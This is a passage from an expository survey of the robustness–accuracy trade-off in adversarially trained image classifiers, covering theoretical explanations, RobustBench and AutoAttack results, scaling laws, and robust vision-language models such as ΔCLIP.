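In an example adapted from theirs, the true value is y = x₁ + x₃, and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), with value 1. The smallest weights that fit it are (0, 0, 1). If we add the perturbed copy (−0.1, −0.1, 1.1), whose true value is also 1, fitting both inputs requires w₃ = 1 and w₁ + w₂ = 1, so the smallest weights become (½, ½, 1). The perturbation no longer changes the prediction, but the predictor now uses x₂, which has no effect on the true value. If x₁ and x₂ vary independently around zero in the test data,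 with variances of 1 and 10, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. The weights (1, 0, 1) would give no error on clean or perturbed inputs.

The extra example correctly constrained the sum w₁ + w₂, but the preference for small weights split it wrongly between the two weights. If the variances had been equal, the error would have fallen from 1 to 0.5. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that extra data cannot increase the clean error when all directions have the same variance, or when the training inputs span every direction. With enough data, the inputs meet the second condition, so the increase in clean error disappears.

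They also analyse robust self-training, which trains an ordinary predictor, uses it to label unlabelled inputs, then trains robustly on both the original data and the newly labelled inputs. In noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting predictor never has a higher clean error than the ordinary one, and its robust error equals its clean error. In the example, the method keeps w₁ + w₂ = 1 while staying as close as possible to the ordinary predictions on typical inputs. This gives w₁ = 10/11 and w₂ = 1/11, and reduces the squared error to 0.09.

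On CIFAR-10, adding 500,000 unlabelled images in this way raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 87.3% to 91.8%. An ordinary network trained with the same images reached 96.4%, so the extra images narrowed the gap to 4.6 points. The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand small rotations and shifts instead of pixel changes, clean accuracy rose slightly.

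As the training set grows, the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training may first increase and then decrease, which would reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrinks as the number of labelled images grows. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improves clean accuracy when images are scarce, especially on MNIST, and reduces it when they are plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues cite concurrent work by Min and colleagues (2020) that proves this rise and fall in a simple model when perturbations are too small to change the true label. With larger perturbations, the loss remains however much data there is.

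### Models that are too simple

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) also assumes that robust classifiers exist, because people seem to be robust, but suggests that such classifiers have to be more complex than the ones we train. In the first of two examples, each coordinate independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the adversary can change every coordinate by up to 0.5. With 40,000 coordinates, their sum has a mean of 800·y and a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is right more than 99.99% of the time without an adversary, but the adversary can shift the sum by 20,000, which is enough to reverse its sign.

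The trade-off between robustness and accuracy in this example comes from restricting the classifier to be linear. A nonlinear classifier can be both accurate and robust if it rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding them up. Rounding undoes every allowed change, so the sum is as accurate under attack as on clean inputs. A linear classifier cannot round. If it uses one coordinate, it is right 51% of the time with or without an attack, while the sum of three is right 51.5% of the time on clean inputs but only 13% of the time under attack.

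The second example resembles Prach and Lampert's, in which a tiny coordinate reveals the label until an adversary erases it. Rounding is not enough here because the label depends on the other coordinates through a function so hard to compute that no reasonably fast program can predict the label noticeably better than by guessing. A robust classifier therefore needs exponentially more time than an ordinary one. Prach and Lampert's learner lacked examples, but here even unlimited examples don't help a small model.

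Hard functions like this are unlikely to occur in nature, as Nakkiran says. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, reach a related conclusion for a much wider range of data. Their law concerns models with p parameters that fit n training examples in d dimensions, when the labels contain some noise. If the model's squared error on the training set is below the noise level, so that it has partly memorised the noise, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

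√(nd/p).

The proof starts from isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions. If a function has Lipschitz constant L, the probability that its value at a random input differs from its average by more than t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), where c is a constant of the distribution. A function that outputs +1 for some examples and −1 for others must be at least 1 away from its average on one group. If both labels are common and random, the probability that one fixed function fits all n examples is therefore about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinguishable functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless p is at least nd/L².

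For CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million. Ignoring constant factors, a model with 50,000 parameters, one per image, would need a Lipschitz constant of about 55, while a model with 154 million parameters would need only about 1. In typical high-dimensional data, roughly nd parameters are also enough for a smooth fit, because a model can store all the training inputs and place a smooth bump of the right sign around each, much as a nearest-neighbour classifier does.

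The constants make the proved bound much weaker. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates it with explicit constants, including a factor of 1/512. With the most favourable values for the other quantities, the bound for data the size of CIFAR-10 exceeds 1 only for models with fewer than about 600 parameters. We can therefore use the law to predict how the required size grows with the data, but not to calculate how large a practical network has to be.

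Bubeck and Sellke compare their law with measurements in a discussion they call highly speculative. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If MNIST images effectively have 15 to 150 dimensions, the law suggests that 1 to 10 million parameters are needed. For ImageNet, the same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robust networks of the time. These estimates depend on guesses about the effective dimension and the noise. The law also concerns the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant, while the experiments measured test accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

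In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace the Lipschitz constant with the average ℓ2 input margin over the data distribution, because rescaling the logits changes the Lipschitz constant without moving the boundary. Consider a classifier with p parameters, trained on n examples of dimension d, whose training error is well below the lowest error its class can reach on new data. They prove that its average margin is at most on the order of √(p/(nd)) or 1/√d, whichever is larger. With about one parameter per example, such a classifier has an average margin of at most order 1/√d, and it needs at least about nd parameters for a margin that doesn't shrink as the dimension grows. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger margins and higher test accuracy.

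*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the original law to data without the isoperimetry property, but all these laws still require noise or some other unavoidable error. Bubeck and Sellke explain that without noise, even a small class of models might contain a smooth function that fits the data perfectly. The noise requirement limits what the laws imply about clean accuracy, because a small model can stay robust by leaving the noisy labels unfitted, which need not cause errors on new images. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. The laws do imply a loss of accuracy if the "noise" includes rare but correctly labelled images that a model can only learn by memorising them.

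### How far the best robust boundary moves

Suppose now that data and model size are unlimited. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, compare two ideal classifiers for a two-class problem. The Bayes classifier gives every input its more probable label and so has the lowest clean error. The ideal robust classifier has the lowest error under attacks of size ε, and its boundary may have any shape. They measure the greatest distance that either classifier's region for a class extends beyond the other's, within a bounded part of the input space.

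This distance is at most a constant times ε if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. Two of the same researchers had earlier proved a bound of order ε^(1/(d+2)), which hardly shrinks with ε when the dimension d is large.

The boundary moves because an attacker can change the predicted class of any input within ε of it. When ε is small, the number of such inputs is roughly proportional to ε times the length of the boundary (or its area, in higher dimensions), so the ideal robust classifier has a shorter boundary, even though this slightly lowers clean accuracy. If one class fills a disc, the robust classifier's disc has a radius smaller by an amount of order ε.

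Rounding off a corner of the boundary at scale r shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which reduces robust error by order εr. It also gives the wrong label to an area of order r². Near the Bayes boundary the probabilities of the two labels differ only by order r, so the extra clean error is of order r³. The two effects balance when r is of order √ε. In the paper's example with a right-angled corner, the tip moves back by about 1.1·√ε, which is 0.11 when ε is 0.01. The boundary there moves eleven times as far as the adversary can move an input, but the extra clean error is only of order ε^1.5.

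The constants depend on the distribution, and in the smooth case they grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. In the Gaussian example with standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.02, for instance, an ℓ2 budget of 0.01 lowers the ratio between the two weights only from about 62 to 56, so the boundary barely turns. A budget of 0.2, ten times the smaller standard deviation, lowers the ratio to 0.57. Budget size also explains why the theorem is compatible with the model of Tsipras and colleagues. The theorem describes what happens as the budget shrinks for a fixed distribution, while their adversary has twice the budget needed to cancel the mean of every weak feature.

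Morris and colleagues obtain the same bounds for a finite training set if it has at least on the order of ε^(−Cd) examples, for some C between 1.5 and 3. In ten dimensions with a budget of ε = 0.1, this is at least about 10¹⁵ examples, so the theorem gives no guarantee for image datasets of realistic size.

### A cost that remains with perfect knowledge

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, measure errors instead of distances. Their measure is a classifier's robust error minus the lowest clean error that any classifier could reach. They prove that it lies between half of the following sum and the whole of it:

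extra clean error + share of inputs within reach of the boundary.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed TRADES, split robust error in a similar way but counted only the correctly classified inputs near the boundary.

Zhang, Peng and Yang then ask for the minimax rate: how small a learning method can keep this measure on the distribution that is worst for it. The answer is the sum of a statistical term, which shrinks as the number of examples n grows, and an adversarial term, which depends on ε but not on n. Take inputs with one coordinate, and suppose that the label probability changes at a bounded rate and that the share of inputs whose probability is within t of one half is at most of order √t. The rate is then

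n^(−1/2) + ε^(3/4),

up to a constant factor. At a budget of 0.01, the second term is about 0.03, and the first reaches that size at n = 1,000. Beyond roughly this point, more examples bring little improvement.

The second term comes from places where the more probable label changes back and forth over short distances. A classifier can follow such a change, which adds error of order ε because inputs on either side of the new boundary are open to attack. Or it can ignore the change and mislabel a stretch of length h, which adds error of order h². When h is about √ε, both options add error of order ε. Knowing the distribution exactly doesn't help, because even the best classifier must do one or the other.

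This result is consistent with the geometric one. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probability of the positive label at x is x itself. The Bayes boundary is at 0.5. For a budget of 0.05, the best robust boundary is also at 0.5, so the geometric distance between the two classifiers is zero and robustness doesn't reduce clean accuracy. But a tenth of all inputs lie within 0.05 of the boundary, and the adversary can make the classifier wrong on every one of them. The lowest possible error therefore rises from 25% on clean inputs to 30.25% under attack, even though the best boundary stays in the same place.

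The "unavoidable" loss is therefore in robust error, and it need not lower clean accuracy. Zhang, Peng and Yang also study when it does. To keep its clean error at the best possible rate, a method must follow more of the small changes in the label, and over a range of budgets its robust error then shrinks more slowly than necessary. In the one-coordinate case with a budget of n^(−1/2), the robust measure is larger by a factor of order n^(1/24). With a million examples, that factor is only about 1.8, ignoring constants.

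Both analyses assume that inputs can occur everywhere, including at the boundary, where the two labels are equally likely. If the labels are certain and the classes are separated by a gap wider than twice the perturbation budget, a boundary in the middle of the gap has no clean or robust error. The analyses therefore apply to photographs only to the extent that some images are truly ambiguous.

### Would more data or larger models remove the cost?

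| Explanation | More data | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate features that the adversary can reverse (Tsipras and colleagues) | Cost remains | Cost remains |
| Robust training on too few examples (Raghunathan and colleagues) | Cost disappears | No reason to expect help |
| Classifiers too simple to be robust (Nakkiran) | Cost remains | Cost disappears, but the model may have to be impractically large |
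| Too few parameters to fit noisy labels smoothly (Bubeck and Sellke) | The required model size grows | Cost disappears at around nd parameters |
| Ambiguous inputs near the boundary (Zhang, Peng and Yang) | Only the statistical part disappears | Adversarial part remains |

The results of Schmidt and colleagues predict that more data raises robust accuracy, but they don't by themselves predict any loss of clean accuracy.

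The results from Raghunathan and colleagues and from Bubeck and Sellke can both hold, although they seem to conflict about large models. In Raghunathan and colleagues' regression example, clean accuracy falls because the model has more parameters than the data can determine, and training selects among the many possible fits by preferring small weights. Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness concerns whether a smooth fit exists at all, and it says that a robust model that fits noisy data needs many more parameters than examples. A larger network may therefore contain a classifier that is both accurate and robust, while training still needs more labelled or unlabelled images to find it.

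## How large is the cost in practice, and how far has it been reduced?

On CIFAR-10, the loss of clean accuracy has shrunk to a few percentage points, but the most robust networks still get about a quarter of test images wrong under attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks published classifiers by their accuracy under attack. The table gives its top network for each dataset and an ordinary network for comparison. The last row comes from AdvXL, a training method presented in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024), and is not in the RobustBench ranking.

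| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Robust WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.52% | 0% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Robust Swin-L | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Robust ViT-g/14 (AdvXL) | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth and its width relative to a standard network. Swin-L and ViT-g/14 are transformers much larger than a ResNet-50, so their higher clean accuracy doesn't mean that robustness can be gained without losing accuracy. The ranking is also ageing, as its newest network dates from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*).

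### What the robust scores measure

Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack on each network, using 10,000 test images for CIFAR-10 and 5,000 for ImageNet. They generally exclude classifiers with random outputs, zero gradients or an optimisation loop at test time, because these features often hinder attacks without moving the decision boundary. If an attack tailored to one network fools it on more images, they list the lower accuracy. The listed figure is only an upper bound on the network's true robust accuracy.

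Tailored attacks change the scores of even the top-ranked networks. MeanSparse modifies an adversarially trained network by suppressing small variations of its features around their average. It raised the accuracy of the WideResNet-94-16 under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, and Bunzel, who uses only AutoAttack scores, ranks the modified network as the most robust for CIFAR-10. But RobustBench also lists an attack adapted to the new component, which lowers the accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the unmodified network. For an older network, MeanSparse raised the accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.07% to 72.08%, but the adapted attack lowered it to 68.94%.

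Without a common test, the errors can be much larger. Eight of the 49 defences in Croce and Hein's AutoAttack study lost more than 30 percentage points, as Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) point out in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*.

### Networks of the same design

Measuring how much clean accuracy is lost to robust training requires comparing networks that differ only in whether they were trained robustly. Bunzel compared published clean accuracies of ordinary networks with those of 186 robust ones. The table includes only the robust networks for which Bunzel judged the ordinary figure to come from the same design.

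| Dataset and budget | Robust networks | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

These averages mix old and new methods, and the best recent networks lose less clean accuracy. One WideResNet-28-10 from 2023 has 92.44% clean and 67.31% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy is 2.3 points below that of the ordinary network of the same design on RobustBench, and 3.6 points below the 96.0% that Bunzel reports for that design. With the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a robust WideResNet-28-10 reaches 95.16% on clean images, which is above the RobustBench baseline but below Bunzel's. Both robust networks were also trained on millions of synthetic images, which might have helped an ordinary network too.

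The cleanest comparison on ImageNet comes from *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), which trained three sizes of one transformer, XCiT, with both ordinary and robust methods. The robust figures below are from RobustBench.

| Network | Ordinary training, clean | Robust training, clean | Robust training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-S12 | 80.36% | 72.34% | 41.78% |
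| XCiT-M12 | 81.71% | 74.04% | 45.24% |
| XCiT-L12 | 82.65% | 73.76% | 47.60% |

Robust training lowered each network's clean accuracy by about a tenth, and the largest network's accuracy fell the most. The best robust ResNet-50 on RobustBench has 64.02% clean accuracy, 12.5 points below the ordinary ResNet-50.

### More images and larger networks

Most of the progress on CIFAR-10 came from training larger networks on more images. The first row of this table shows Mądry and colleagues' network, and all scores are for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255.

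| Year | WideResNet | Images beyond the training set | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 34-10 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | 70-16 | Additional images | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 28-10 | 1 million synthetic | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 2021 | 70-16 | 1 million synthetic | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 2021 | 106-16 | 1 million synthetic | 88.50% | 64.58% |
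| 2023 | 70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two networks from 2020 come from the same paper and have the same design. The additional images raised clean accuracy by 5.8 points and robust accuracy by 8.7, as expected if part of the lost accuracy comes from having too few examples. The three networks from 2021 also come from a single paper. Enlarging the network from 28-10 to 70-16 added 3.5 points of robust accuracy, but making it even deeper added only 0.4 and did not improve clean accuracy.

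The 2024 record belongs to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who asked in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* how far this can go. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, showing the network almost every image only once. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. They then fitted the loss on test images with the formula

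loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. B and E depend on image quality. The loss here is that of TRADES, which combines clean and attacked images. E is the part that no amount of data or network size removes.

The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and dataset size. With good synthetic images, the two should grow at about the same rate, and by that standard the 2023 record holder was too large for its data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same training computation on a network of 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, and it reached 71.59% robust accuracy, 0.9 points more than the larger one. Another network, which never trained on a real CIFAR-10 image, reached 71.7% robust accuracy and 93.27% accuracy on clean images.

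With unlimited computation and perfect synthetic images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%. Getting close to that would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for the record network. This projection is fragile because it spans nine orders of magnitude and covers only one family of networks and one training recipe. I would put more trust in the formula's prediction near current scales, that each further point of robust accuracy from scale alone is starting to take a very large amount of extra computation.

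### Robust overfitting

Extra images help partly because adversarial training overfits badly. The experiment by Yang and colleagues showed this in the wide gap between accuracy on training images and on test images. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that as training continues, robust accuracy on test images peaks and then falls while it keeps rising on training images, a pattern they called robust overfitting.

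"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" proposes stopping training when robust accuracy on held-out data peaks. With plain adversarial training stopped this way, its WideResNet-34-20 reaches 53.42% robust accuracy on RobustBench, about the same as the 53.08% of the TRADES network, which is half as wide. Some of the apparent advantage of newer losses over plain adversarial training may therefore have come from when training stopped.

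Bartoldson and colleagues also reduce the problem by averaging the network's weights over the course of training and by supplying so many synthetic images that the network rarely sees one twice. But a network can overfit to the flaws of the image generator. With poorer generators, the loss stopped improving at smaller dataset sizes, so beyond some point, reducing it further requires better images rather than more of them.

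### Methods aimed at the cost itself

Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli argue that adversarial training moves the boundary farther than necessary in some directions, which lowers clean accuracy without making the classifier more robust at the chosen budget. Their method, helper-based adversarial training, adds examples that lie beyond the attacked images and have a different label, so the boundary can't move too far.

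RobustBench allows a rough test, because it also lists ordinary adversarial training of the same designs with a million synthetic images.

| Network | Without helper examples | With helper examples |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 83.53% clean, 56.66% robust | 86.86% clean, 57.09% robust |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 87.33% clean, 60.73% robust | 88.16% clean, 60.97% robust |

The smaller network gained 3.3 points of clean accuracy without losing robustness, so at least that much of its loss in clean accuracy was avoidable. The larger one gained only 0.8 points. The networks come from different research groups, so other details of training may account for part of the difference.

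Setting a separate perturbation budget for each image has worked less well here. MMA training, which does this, has 84.36% clean and 41.44% robust accuracy on RobustBench. Both are lower than the 2018 network's figures, although the MMA network is also narrower.

Another approach changes neither kind of training and instead combines an ordinary network with a robust one, for example by adding 0.4 times the ordinary network's probabilities to 0.6 times the robust network's. At worst, an attack makes the ordinary network give a wrong class probability 1 and the correct class 0, which puts the correct class behind by 0.4 in the combined total. The combination therefore still classifies the image correctly as long as the robust network's lead for the correct class exceeds 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, under every perturbation within the budget. On a clean image where the robust network puts a wrong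 class ahead by only 0.1, an ordinary network that puts the correct class ahead by 0.9 corrects the mistake, because 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 is larger than 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06.

The table below gives results for MixedNUTS, a nonlinear version of this idea. The middle column shows the most robust single network of the same design as MixedNUTS's robust half.

| Dataset | Robust network alone | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|
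| CIFAR-10 | 93.25% clean, 70.69% robust | 95.19% clean, 69.71% robust |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% clean, 42.66% robust | 83.08% clean, 41.80% robust |
| ImageNet | 78.62% clean, 59.68% robust | 81.48% clean, 58.50% robust |

Combining the ordinary and robust networks recovers between 2 and 8 points of clean accuracy and loses about one point of robust accuracy. It requires running two large networks on every image. It also doesn't move the boundary away from the images it gains. Only the ordinary network gets these images right, and an adversary can still change the combined classifier's answer on them. This may not matter to someone choosing a classifier, but it leaves open whether a single boundary could be both accurate and far from the images.

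### Budgets that change the true label

Robust training assumes that the correct label stays the same everywhere within the budget. Suppose the true label on a line changes from −1 to +1 at 0, and a training point at 0.1 has label +1. With a budget of 0.2, the robust loss rewards the answer +1 at −0.1, where the correct answer is −1. A classifier that learns this is too invariant, because it keeps its answer when the object has changed. Ordinary adversarial examples exploit the opposite fault, in which a change that leaves the object the same alters the classifier's answer. A benchmark that assumes a constant label counts the invariant classifier's mistake as a success.

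Bartoldson and colleagues looked for such cases among the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked images and rated their confidence, and the three people later labelled the clean versions too. An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labelled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the whole test set. In 39% of these, the attack had made the image look like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

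If people would get all the other 7,371 images right, their average accuracy on the attacked test set is 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling formula. The agreement may be partly luck. From the published averages, the three people correctly labelled about 64% of the 2,629 attacked images and roughly 89% of the clean versions. Because they also mislabelled about a tenth of the clean versions, the attack accounts for only about 6.6 of the 9.5 points they lost. Three colleagues are also a small sample, and the attack was designed to fool the network rather than people. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%, so most of the network's errors are real ones.

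The result weakens Raghunathan and colleagues' argument that the cost is avoidable, because that argument assumes the perturbations don't change what people see. At 8/255, on images this small, that assumption usually holds, but not always. The wide separation that Yang and colleagues found doesn't rule out exceptions, because they measured distances between existing images, and an attack creates new ones. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues (2023), who found that attacks fool people more easily when the attacks target a robust network. This makes sense if a robust network no longer uses the fragile patterns, because an attack then has to change something visible.

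### Large pretrained models

Adversarial training multiplies the computation for each training step, which long limited it to small networks and datasets. AdvXL reduces this computation by training in two stages. The network first trains for a long time on shrunken images with an attack of one or two steps, then briefly on full-size images with a three-step attack. Images from the web have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match each attacked image to a list of numbers that a fixed, pretrained text network produces from the caption.

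Wang and colleagues varied the network, the data and the length of training. These ImageNet accuracies are for an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

| Network | Training data | Clean | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/16 | ImageNet, 1.3 million images | 74.8% | 54.7% |
| ViT-L/16 | Plus ImageNet-21K, 13 million | 75.8% | 56.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | The same, first stage three times as long | 77.2% | 58.3% |
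| ViT-L/16 | Plus LAION-400M, 400 million | 80.5% | 62.2% |
| ViT-H/14 | Plus DataComp-1B, 1.3 billion | 83.3% | 68.2% |

Both accuracies rise in every row, and the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 15. The second row used no more training steps than the first, so more varied images help even without longer training. Enlarging the network helped little without more data. On ImageNet alone, ViT-H/14 was only 0.2 points more robust than ViT-L/16, but with ImageNet-21K and longer training the difference was 2.2 points.

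The 83.9% and 71.0% in the first table are from the largest network, which has a billion parameters. It also kept 70.4% accuracy under ℓ2 changes of size 2, although it was trained only against ℓ∞ changes. Its clean accuracy of 83.9% is 7 points below the 91.0% of the best ordinary ImageNet classifier in Bunzel's comparison. The two classifiers also differ in design and training data, so the 7-point gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost to robust training at this scale.

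The most favourable result for vision-language models has a similar problem. OpenAI's CLIP learns from captioned images and can then classify photographs by comparing them with class names, without training on the task. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a version called ΔCLIP adversarially from the start on DataComp-1B. Earlier methods, such as TeCoA and FARE, had only adjusted a finished CLIP on ImageNet. The last column is for ImageNet-A, which contains unaltered photographs chosen because classifiers often mislabel them.

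| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | ImageNet-A, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-L/14, larger input images) | 76.6% | 0% | 77.5% |
| CLIP adjusted with TeCoA | 74.9% | 42.5% | 19.8% |
| CLIP adjusted with FARE | 70.8% | 35.4% | 23.7% |
| ΔCLIP (ViT-H/14) | 74.8% | 60.0% | 46.1% |

Wang and colleagues say that robust training reduces clean performance little or not at all. ΔCLIP differs from CLIP by only 1.8 points on ImageNet and does better on drawings and sketches, but it is 31 points worse on ImageNet-A. However, ΔCLIP is a larger network than CLIP and learned from about three times as many images, which could offset a drop in ImageNet accuracy from robust training. The difference on ImageNet-A may not come from robust training, because OpenCLIP, an ordinary model of CLIP's design trained on LAION-400M, scores only 46.5% there.
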